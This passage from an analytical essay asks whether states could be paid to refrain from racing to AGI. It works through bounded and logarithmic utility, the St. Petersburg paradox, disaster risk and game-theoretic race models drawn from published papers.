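In the running example, this price is 0.1 × *c* × 10,000, so a buyer who can raise 500 cannot meet it if *c* is above 50%. If the total value were 1,000,000, the buyer could not meet the price at any capture rate above 0.5%, and Nordhaus's 2% would give a price of 2,000. So a low capture rate makes a deal affordable only if the total value is not too large.

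The share of the gains that the first state keeps depends mainly on how long its lead lasts. Suppose that AGI adds the same amount to output every year forever, and that the first state keeps all of it until a rival catches up and none afterwards. With a 5% discount rate, the results are as follows.

| Length of the lead | Share of total value captured | Price of restraint in the running example |
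|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.8% | 28 |
| 14 months | 5.5% | 55 |
| 5 years | 22% | 216 |
| 14 years | 49% | 495 |
| 30 years | 77% | 769 |
| For ever | 100% | 1,000 |

A seven-month lead gives a figure close to Nordhaus's, though he used a different method. The winner would have to keep everyone else out for more than 14 years to capture over 50% of the gains, and even longer if the gains took time to build up.

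An infinite prize is different because 2% of it is still infinite. Every finite payment would be too small to buy restraint only if the amount the winner keeps grows without limit. A permanent lead could produce that growth, but a seven-month lead could do so only if the gains within those months were unlimited.

A low capture rate lowers the price of restraint much less if the aim is to stop everyone. The price of 20 covers only what our state loses by not being first, on the assumption that it can still use an AGI that someone else builds. Under a worldwide halt there would be no AGI to use. Suppose the winner would get 2% of the 10,000 and our state would get a tenth of the remaining 9,800 whoever won. A worldwide halt would cost our state that 980 as well as the 20, so its price is back at 1,000. (This matches the original price only because the state's share of the users' gains happens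 to equal its chance of winning.) Much of the cost of restraint in Sytsma's estimate is a loss of this kind, because the estimate covers the whole economy. Countries with no hope of winning the race would lose these benefits too, and might also want compensation.

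## Does extra wealth and security lose value to a state that already has a lot?

Every price so far has assumed that the state counts each unit of wealth equally, so that gaining 10,000 is a hundred times as good as gaining 100. Mathematicians began to doubt this assumption about 300 years ago because of a coin game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. With each extra flip the prize doubles and its probability halves, so every possible outcome adds exactly $1 to the average:

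½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713. The game is named after the journal in which his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738. Someone who valued gambles at their average payoff would pay any finite sum to play once, although three players in four win $4 or less. The argument that no payment can stop a state from seeking AGI has the same structure, since very rare outcomes push the average above any sum on offer.

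Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less the more you have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. He proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling adds the same amount. A player with no other money would then value the game at just $4. Gabriel Cramér had reached a similar solution ten years earlier. He thought a sensible person would get no more use from 20 million coins than from 10 million. He also showed that if utility instead rises with the square root of the prize, which levels off more gradually, the game is worth about 2.9 coins (in a version with prizes half as large).

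### Why a logarithm is not enough

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of Bernoulli's game finite, but it doesn't do so for every similar game. Suppose the prizes are 10² dollars, then 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶, with the number of zeros doubling at each flip. The base-10 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The same problem arises for any utility function without an upper limit, however slowly it rises, because someone can always choose prizes large enough for their utilities to double at each flip. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed this out in 1934 and concluded that utility must have an upper limit, according to HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox*.

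Utility with such a limit is called bounded. If utility is bounded, no gamble can have infinite expected utility, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Every gamble that the state might lose also has a finite price, provided that money can bring the state close enough to the limit.

### What the curve does to the price

Take the state with wealth 100 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000. The certainty equivalent of its gamble is the sure amount of wealth that it values exactly as much as racing. Subtracting the 100 it already has gives its price. With logarithmic utility,

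ln(certainty equivalent) = 0.1 · ln(10,100) + 0.9 · ln(100),

which gives a certainty equivalent of about 159 and a price of about 59. The state asked for 1,000 when it counted every unit equally.

Now suppose the state's utility is u(x) = −1/x. The values are negative, but only the differences between them matter. Utility rises from −0.01 at a wealth of 100 to −0.005 at 200, and it approaches 0 but never reaches it. Doubling the state's wealth from 100 therefore takes its utility halfway to that limit, and any further gain in wealth, however large, adds less than another 0.005. The certainty equivalent is about 111, so the price is about 11.

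To find the most this state could ever ask for, let the prize grow without limit. The utility of winning approaches 0, so winning drops out of the calculation and only the chance of losing remains:

−1/(w + T) = p · 0 − (1 − p)/w

w + T = w/(1 − p)

T = w · p/(1 − p).

With *w* = 100 and *p* = 0.1, the ceiling on the price is 11.1.

| Prize | Price if every unit counts equally | Price with ln(x) | Price with −1/x |
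|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 59 | 10.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 151 | 11.11 |
| 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 900 | 11.11 |
| unlimited | no finite price | no finite price | 11.11 |

A buyer who can raise 500 could compensate a state with utility −1/x for holding back, whatever AGI turned out to be worth. If the state had logarithmic utility, the same buyer could compensate it only if the prize was below about 6 billion. Now suppose the winner gained the equivalent of its present wealth from each of the 10²⁰ stars that a civilisation from Earth might reach. The state with logarithmic utility would then require 9,900, or 99 times everything it owns. Logarithmic utility therefore makes it cheap to compensate a state for giving up an ordinary fortune, but not quite for giving up a prize this large.

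The ceiling depends on the odds of winning. A state with utility −1/x and a 50% chance of winning would ask for up to 100, and one with a 99% chance for up to 9,900. The ceiling also depends on how sharply the utility curve bends, which economists measure with γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A γ of 0 means that every unit counts equally, 1 gives logarithmic utility and 2 gives −1/x. Utility is bounded above whenever γ exceeds 1, but the ceiling on our state's price falls from 187 at a γ of 1.1 to 5.4 at 3.

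A richer state with logarithmic utility would demand more money to give up the same gamble, because its wealth reduces the value of the payment as well as the prize. If it had 1,000 instead of 100, it would ask for 271. If it had 100,000, it would ask for 958, nearly as much as a state that counted every unit equally. Diminishing value lowers the price substantially only when the prize is large compared with what the state already owns. Advocates of racing describe such a case, with a prize far larger than any existing economy.

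### Fat tails lose much of their force

A curved utility function also tames most of the fat-tailed prizes that have an infinite average. For a power law with minimum *x* and exponent α, the expected logarithm of the prize is

ln(x) + 1/α,

which is finite for every α above zero. Each further factor of ten adds the same amount of utility but is less likely than the one before by a constant ratio, so the contributions shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum.

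A prize of at least 1,000 with α = 1 has an infinite mean, but with logarithmic utility our state would give up a 10% chance of it for about 40. Even with the heavier tail at α = 0.5, the price is only about 54. Under logarithmic utility, then, negotiators who disagreed sharply about the tail would differ little on the compensation.

This result does not hold for Menger's prizes, because their tail is fatter than any power law, or for infinite payoffs. If a state with logarithmic utility gave even a 1% chance to a model with infinite output, no finite compensation would be enough, whereas a state with utility −1/x would never ask for more than 11.1.

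### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used the same family of curves to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to use it, and an extra year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). For Americans today the ratio is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

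The answer depends on how fast the value of life rises as people get richer. In Jones's model, society should stop running the AI once that value reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, the value rises slowly and consumption has to increase 55-fold first, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If γ is 3, society should run the AI for 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under any of these utility curves. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up", so the comparison between curves is more informative than any single answer.

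In his second model, society takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for 10% annual growth, and for an immediate singularity in which consumption becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
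|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. With a γ of 2, utility has a ceiling, so infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth. For the same reason, the prize hardly affects the price in our example once utility is near its ceiling.

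Jones's curves also imply that rich societies should be more cautious than poor ones, because they have less to gain from higher consumption and mostly stand to lose lives that are already good. This is consistent with the finding that rich states ask for more money, since a payment only adds to what they already have plenty of, while a catastrophe would take all of it away.

The high value that people in rich countries place on their lives should also make those countries willing to pay for restraint. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce the existential risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. If paying a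 rival to hold back reduced that risk, the payment could come out of this budget.

### Longer lives could remove the ceiling

The columns for longer lives show the main weakness in the case for a low price, which is that the ceiling on how good a year can be limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years. As Jones puts it, extra years are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2 and growth is 10%.

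This matters for compensation because a fixed payment buys consumption. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, the future without AI is worth 325 units of utility. Unlimited consumption starting today would raise that to 350, while doubling life expectancy with growth unchanged would raise it to 438. A state with more than a 22% chance of doubling life expectancy would therefore turn down any amount of money, even though its utility from consumption is bounded. With a 10% chance, a deal is possible in principle, but the payment would have to raise consumption permanently by more than 80%.

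These prices apply only if holding back means the state's people miss out on longer lives. They would under a worldwide halt, but not if the state could import the medicine. Governments with ageing populations might find losing those extra years harder to accept than any loss of income. If so, a buyer might do better to fund medical research than to offer cash.

Giving more weight to the future makes longer lives matter even more. In Jones's calculations, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If the same event also doubles lifespans, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

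Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by counting only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

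Years of life may have diminishing value as well. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. He uses a γ of 0.26 for life-years, a typical figure from health economics, which means their value diminishes very slowly. In the choice between 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. He also finds that waiting for safety research is often better than launching at once, so a prize this large doesn't necessarily rule out a delay.

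### Do states value wealth and power this way?

Jones calibrates his curves to the amounts individual Americans will give up to avoid a risk of death. The curves would apply to a government that spread AGI's gains evenly and cared only about its citizens' welfare. Real governments answer to leaders, parties and ministries with different aims, and a state has a utility function only in the sense that its choices are consistent enough to fit one. There is little direct evidence about which curve would fit the United States or China.

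Bostrom and colleagues claim that the value of extra wealth falls fairly quickly for most actors, and they find it plausible that the same is true of power for typical individuals. They point out that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is persuasive about ordinary people, but less so about the kind of person who comes to lead a great power.

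Their better argument for states is that many public aims would cost relatively little in a very rich world. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. A government that wanted to end poverty or provide excellent healthcare could do so with a small share of that output. Further growth would still be welcome, but it would matter much less.

Security may work as a threshold. A country that nobody can successfully invade gains little from becoming twice as hard to invade, which is why North Korea's small arsenal adds so much to its security. Suppose our state has 100, needs 150 to be secure, and cares about nothing beyond that. It would hold back in exchange for 50, whether the prize was 10,000 or infinite, because 50 would make it secure for certain. If it already felt secure with 100, it would ask for nothing. But the threshold could move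 if a rival's AGI might defeat any defense that 150 could buy, and the payment would then be useless without some assurance about the rival.

Some leaders want things that keep their value however much they already have. A ruler may seek glory or permanent rule, which money can't buy, so placing a low value on extra money would make that ruler harder to buy off. An ideological movement that wants as many people as possible to live by its principles could use a second galaxy as fully as the first. It could use the buyer's money just as fully, so its price would be finite but would rise in proportion to the prize, as in the original calculation. A state may also value power only relative to its rivals, in which case getting richer alongside them would not make it any more satisfied.

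Even a government with modest aims may gamble if it thinks it is losing. According to prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they often take greater risks to avoid a sure loss than to make a gain. A leader who expected to win the AI race may see second place as a loss even if the country is richer than ever. An offer of 11 would then feel insulting, because the leader would compare it with the 10,000 that seemed within reach rather than the 100 the state has now.

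Different states, and successive governments of the same state, may therefore have different curves. A bounded curve seems a reasonable description of a government that mainly wants prosperity and safety at home, but it is a poor description of one that wants to remake the world.

### Is it reasonable to put a ceiling on value?

Philosophers have their own objections to bounded utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers 100 years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each exchange seems well worth making, but after 50,000 exchanges the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

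Beckstead and Thomas call someone "reckless" if they always accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a vastly better outcome. For any sure benefit, there is some larger prize that such a person would prefer even at minuscule odds. (Whether such odds deserve their full weight is a separate question.) A state whose price for restraint rises without limit as the prize grows is reckless in this sense. Someone who at some point refuses the exchange is "timid". The only way to avoid being either reckless or timid is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

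Bounded utility makes a chooser timid. Our state with utility −1/x would rather have a 10% chance of winning 10,000 than a 9.9% chance of winning an unlimited amount. Turning down the second gamble seems strange, and Beckstead and Thomas think it is stranger still when the prizes are lives. They compare a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people with a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³, and show that one can get from the first to the second in a thousand steps, each of which looks like a clear improvement. If the rescue goes ahead, each step almost certainly multiplies the number of people who benefit by ten, and in the unlikely event of a fault it reduces that number by one.

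A ceiling on value can also make the value of an act depend on unrelated things. If enough good had already happened in distant galaxies, the total might be so near the ceiling that relieving extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that the chance of one extra headache could outweigh an equal chance of a huge number of additional happy lives. Kosonen also shows that if total welfare is what matters, an agent with bounded utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

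Defenders of bounded utility reply that unbounded utility leads to even worse choices. In an argument that Kosonen credits to Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, the prizes in a St. Petersburg game are happy lives, and a slightly better version adds one life to every prize. A player who counts every life equally, and so has unbounded utility, holds the better version. Whatever finite prize the player wins will be disappointing, because a fresh game has infinite expected value, so the player will give up the prize and $100 to play the ordinary version. A player who foresees this will pay $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, even though keeping the better version was free. A state whose bid for AGI had infinite expected utility would be in much the same position, because however well its AGI turned out, it would wish it could race again.

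Another defense of bounded utility appeals to the axioms behind expected utility. The continuity axiom requires that if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. If C were infinitely good, any chance of it would be better than B, so no such gamble would exist. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. But this argument is only as convincing as the axioms. The essay *Utility need not be bounded* objects that choosing the axioms because they imply a ceiling is circular, and *Decision theory unbound* (2024) develops a decision theory that allows unbounded ethical value.

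Most of these objections matter less than they seem to for a state selling its restraint, because they are strongest when applied to the value of other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that even years of happy life have bounded value to the person living them, but they don't extend that doubt to money. A finance ministry can treat its trillionth dollar as nearly worthless without implying the same about the trillionth life. The price of restraint also depends on what a state actually values, not on what it ought to value. If a government stops caring about wealth beyond some point, a buyer can pay it to hold back, even if a philosopher would call its preferences timid.

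## How do poor odds and the risk of disaster change the price?

A state with little chance of being first should ask for less. If it counts every unit equally, its price is *p* · *V*, so a 10% chance of winning 10,000 is worth 1,000 and a 1% chance is worth 100. The same fall in odds lowers the price from 59 to about 5 with logarithmic utility, and from 11 to about 1 with u(x) = −1/x. Most governments have poor odds, so they would be cheap to buy off if all they wanted was to win the race.

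However low the odds, though, a large enough prize brings the price back up unless utility has a ceiling. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion has the same expected value as a 10% chance of 10,000. But a state with utility −1/x, which has a ceiling of zero, and a one-in-a-million chance would never ask for more than 0.0001.

Poor odds also don't make it cheap to stop everyone. If one of the states is certain to win, their chances add up to 100%. Suppose our state has a 10% chance of winning and its only rival has a 90% chance. If both value every unit of the prize equally, they ask for 1,000 and 9,000 units, which together equal the whole prize.

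### What a risk of disaster does to the price

So far the race could not leave our state with less than the 100 it has now. But AGI might bring a disaster, such as loss of control over the system, that ruins all sides. Suppose the race ends in disaster with probability *d*, and that a disaster leaves our state with 1. Otherwise it has the same 10% chance of winning as before. The alternative is a mutual halt, in which both states verifiably stop and ours keeps its 100. Without any payment, racing is better as long as

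(1 − d) · [0.1 · u(10,100) + 0.9 · u(100)] + d · u(1) > u(100).

If every unit counts equally, the bracket equals 1,100, and the state is indifferent when

1,100 · (1 − d) + 1 · d = 100

d = 1,000 / 1,099 ≈ 91%.

With logarithmic utility, the bracket is 5.067, u(1) is 0 and u(100) is 4.605, so

5.067 · (1 − d) = 4.605

d ≈ 9%.

With u(x) = −1/x, the bracket is −0.00901, u(1) is −1 and u(100) is −0.01, so

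−0.00901 · (1 − d) − d = −0.01

d ≈ 0.1%.

The next table gives the price of joining a mutual halt at different risks. A negative price means the state would pay that much to bring about the halt.

| Chance of disaster | Every unit counts equally | ln(x) | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 59 | 11 |
| 1% | 989 | 51 | −47 |
| 5% | 945 | 23 | −83 |
| 15% | 835 | −26 | −94 |
| 40% | 560 | −79 | −98 |

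As the prize grows without limit, the break-even risk approaches 100% for the first two kinds of state but stays at about 0.1% for the one with −1/x.

The lower break-even risks depend heavily on how bad the disaster is. If it leaves the state with 0.01 instead of 1, the logarithmic figure falls from 9% to about 5% and the figure for −1/x falls to 0.001%, while the 91% figure hardly changes. If it leaves nothing, no risk is acceptable under either curved utility function. Jones avoids this problem by setting the utility of death at zero and fitting his curves to the value of an American life, so his cut-offs for extinction fall less steeply as the curve bends more. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and their cut-offs might be lower.

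Nobody knows the real risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk of disaster from a race to superintelligence. They cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control, though median forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5%. The 15% is a judgement based on these surveys, none of which produced that figure. At 15%, a state with logarithmic utility would pay for a halt, while one that counts every unit equally would still demand 835 units. Two governments that agree on the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

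During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was above about three in a million. That limit is over 300 times stricter than the break-even risk for −1/x. The calculated risk was slightly below Compton's limit, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

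### What the rival does

These prices are for a mutual halt. Suppose instead that the rival carries on regardless, and that disaster is equally likely whether our state joins the race or not. If a disaster would also wipe out the payment, the state will stay out for *T* if

(1 − d) · u(100 + T) + d · u(1) ≥ (1 − d) · [0.1 · u(10,100) + 0.9 · u(100)] + d · u(1).

The disaster term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and the price goes back to 1,000, 59 or 11 however large the risk. At a 15% risk, a state with logarithmic utility would pay 26 for a mutual halt but demand 59 to stop alone.

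Losing may also cost the state some of what it has now. Leave disaster aside and suppose that the loser falls from 100 to 10. With logarithmic utility, the race is then worth

0.1 · ln(10,100) + 0.9 · ln(10) ≈ 2.99,

which is the utility of having about 20 for certain. An assurance of keeping 100 is worth five times as much, so the state needs no cash to accept a mutual halt. But if the rival carries on, nobody can give that assurance. Staying out would leave the state with 10, so it races for the sake of the 20. A payment of 10 would make it indifferent, but it would still end up with only a fifth of its present wealth.

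The favourite, a rival with the same wealth and logarithmic utility but a 90% chance of winning, would value the race at about 5,060 and want nearly 5,000 to give it up. If the race could also end in a disaster that left it with 1, it would agree to halt without payment only if the chance of disaster exceeded 46%. So under logarithmic utility the favourite needs money to stop, whereas the weaker state needs a promise. With −1/x utility, even the favourite would rather keep its 100 than race, because it would value the race at only about 99.

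Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If both claims are right, an American attempt to get there first could lead China to start racing too.

### The first model of the race

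Game theorists study such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to apply this method to an AI race in which competitors cut corners on safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

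Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* · *e* more than a rival's win. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = µ / (e · n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

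| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely in this model. Information also adds to the danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This could be a problem for a treaty that relies on monitoring, although the model has no treaty and its teams can't choose to stop. The model also caps enmity at 1, which rules out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

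### Why states might race at a loss

The cancellation in our example is the central result of Tan's model, in which two states decide whether to deploy AGI. Let *q* be the chance that AGI is safe, *V* its value, *I* the cost of building it and *D* the cost of a disaster to each state. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

leader: q · V − (1 − q) · D − I

follower: −(1 − q) · D.

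Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*q*, however large *D* is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*) · *D*)/*q*. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

If an AGI costs 10 to build and is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the suicide region covers AGI values from 12.5 to 262.5. At a value of 100, a state that deploys AGI expects to lose 130, but it expects to lose 200 if its rival deploys first, so it goes ahead. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so states race at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

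Fear of disaster can even be a reason to race. If a state thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first saves it an expected 100, so in this example it would deploy even if the AGI had no other benefit. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the people who run AI companies and say they must lead because their competitors are less careful.

Tan's result depends on leaving out the case in which neither state deploys, where both would get 0 instead of losing 130. He leaves it out because he assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will carry on. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The formula for the first-strike threshold has the same form as the one for the upper limit of the suicide region. If both states could reliably halt,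 a worse AGI disaster would likewise make deployment less attractive. Tan accepts that a state could wait if monitoring showed that its rival was years from deployment, but he expects a rush to deploy once either side gets close. He also thinks voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he prefers remedies that change them, including a shared prize.

Companies may face the same trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each one, yet they all race. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers the disaster whether or not it takes part, so it may as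 well try to win. However, if one firm could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors would slow down too. A race between two states might also have fewer competitors than the critical number.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and above the critical number it also makes disaster more likely. This should worry anyone offering cash for restraint, because a state could take the payment, later break the deal, and spend the money on racing.

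Polborn's earlier model suggests that players may race recklessly even for a small prize. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology, and looser restraints give it a better chance of winning. If the loosest player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is stricter than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint. If a small lead almost guarantees a win, they abandon restraint entirely, even when the prize is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

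Whether the players can settle on a safer level depends only on the player that values winning most, so a buyer would gain nothing by paying the more cautious states. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only careful player. However, Polborn notes that players might naturally settle on the best equilibrium available.

In Polborn's model, disaster is most likely with two rivals when the prize is small, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' table shows a higher risk with five teams than with two. The results differ because the models differ in whose carelessness matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless team causes a disaster only if it wins, which becomes less likely as more teams compete. In Polborn's, the most careless player endangers everyone even if it loses, and a little extra carelessness improves its chance of winning less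 when it has many rivals.

### When a halt can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, include the option that Tan leaves out. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but one that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has only a chance *x* of being first. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile if

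(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c.

With *A* at 10,000, *B* at 1,000 and *x* at 30%, the left side is 1,800. If the shared cost is below 1,800, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the cost is higher, they are in a coordination game, where neither wants to accelerate first but each will if it expects the other to, because it would then bear *c* either way. The cost then cancels out of the decision, as it does in Tan's model, so the two models differ mainly in whether states can still choose before the race starts. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint would require ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

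They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. Countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. A mutual normal pace is stable if these returns are higher for a country that keeps to it than for one that accelerates alone, by more than

((1 − p) / p) · [(0.5 − x) · (A − B) − c].

Regular payments for restraint could make up this difference. If *c* is 1,000 in the example above and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, about 42 a round would be enough (assuming the ordinary returns are otherwise equal). At a 50% chance, it would take 800 a round. A buyer would therefore do better to make the deal early, while AGI still seems far off.

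The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. If both sides have stopped, a state that secretly resumes will either win or cause a disaster, so the halt is stable when the expected loss from disaster exceeds the expected gain from winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a disaster risk above 10% is enough to make the halt stable. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a rival that has really stopped can't win.

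Roussel and colleagues change another assumption by making the risk depend only on the winner's own caution, so a state that pauses makes the world safer even if its rival races. Each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of disaster if it wins, or races, which makes it more likely to win but brings a 15% risk of disaster if it does. The harm from a disaster is measured relative to a safe win, which counts as 1. The outcome also depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is.

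They identify four "strategic worlds". The table shows which costs of disaster produce each world in their formulas when the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on their scale).

| World | Stable outcome | Two equal states | A leader with an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
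| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

For equal states, doubling the uncertainty lowers one threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to about 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. The thresholds also fall if losing is somewhat less bad.

States give up much less by pausing in this model than by halting in our example. When two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of winning safely, which a permanent halt would remove. If the states valued a world without superintelligence no more than losing the race safely, they would keep to the halt only if disaster were at least 5.7 times as bad as a safe win was good, compared with 1.6 times for the pause.

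### What critics of a halt reply

Many critics say a halt would let China win the race. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that also binds China. Our example supports the argument against stopping alone, since the state there demands 59 to do so at any level of risk.

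Aschenbrenner's objection also applies to mutual halts. He argues that any government that took safety seriously would also understand how much power was at stake, so in a close race either side could too easily break out of a treaty. In the models above, a state that breaks out accepts the same risk of disaster that made it sign. If it thinks that risk is large, it has little reason to cheat, though it may still fear that a less worried rival will.

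Governments may not think the risk is large. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they lack concrete evidence, and suggest that states might risk even nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues believe concern is growing, citing the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since. These steps required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence that any government would give up the race.

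A final objection is that a halt has its own dangers. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence. In the running example, the state then couldn't count on keeping its 100 if it halted. If a halt left it with 80, the break-even risk of disaster would rise from about 9% to 13.5% with logarithmic utility, and from 0.1% to 0.35% with −1/x.

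## Is the case for racing a form of Pascal's mugging?

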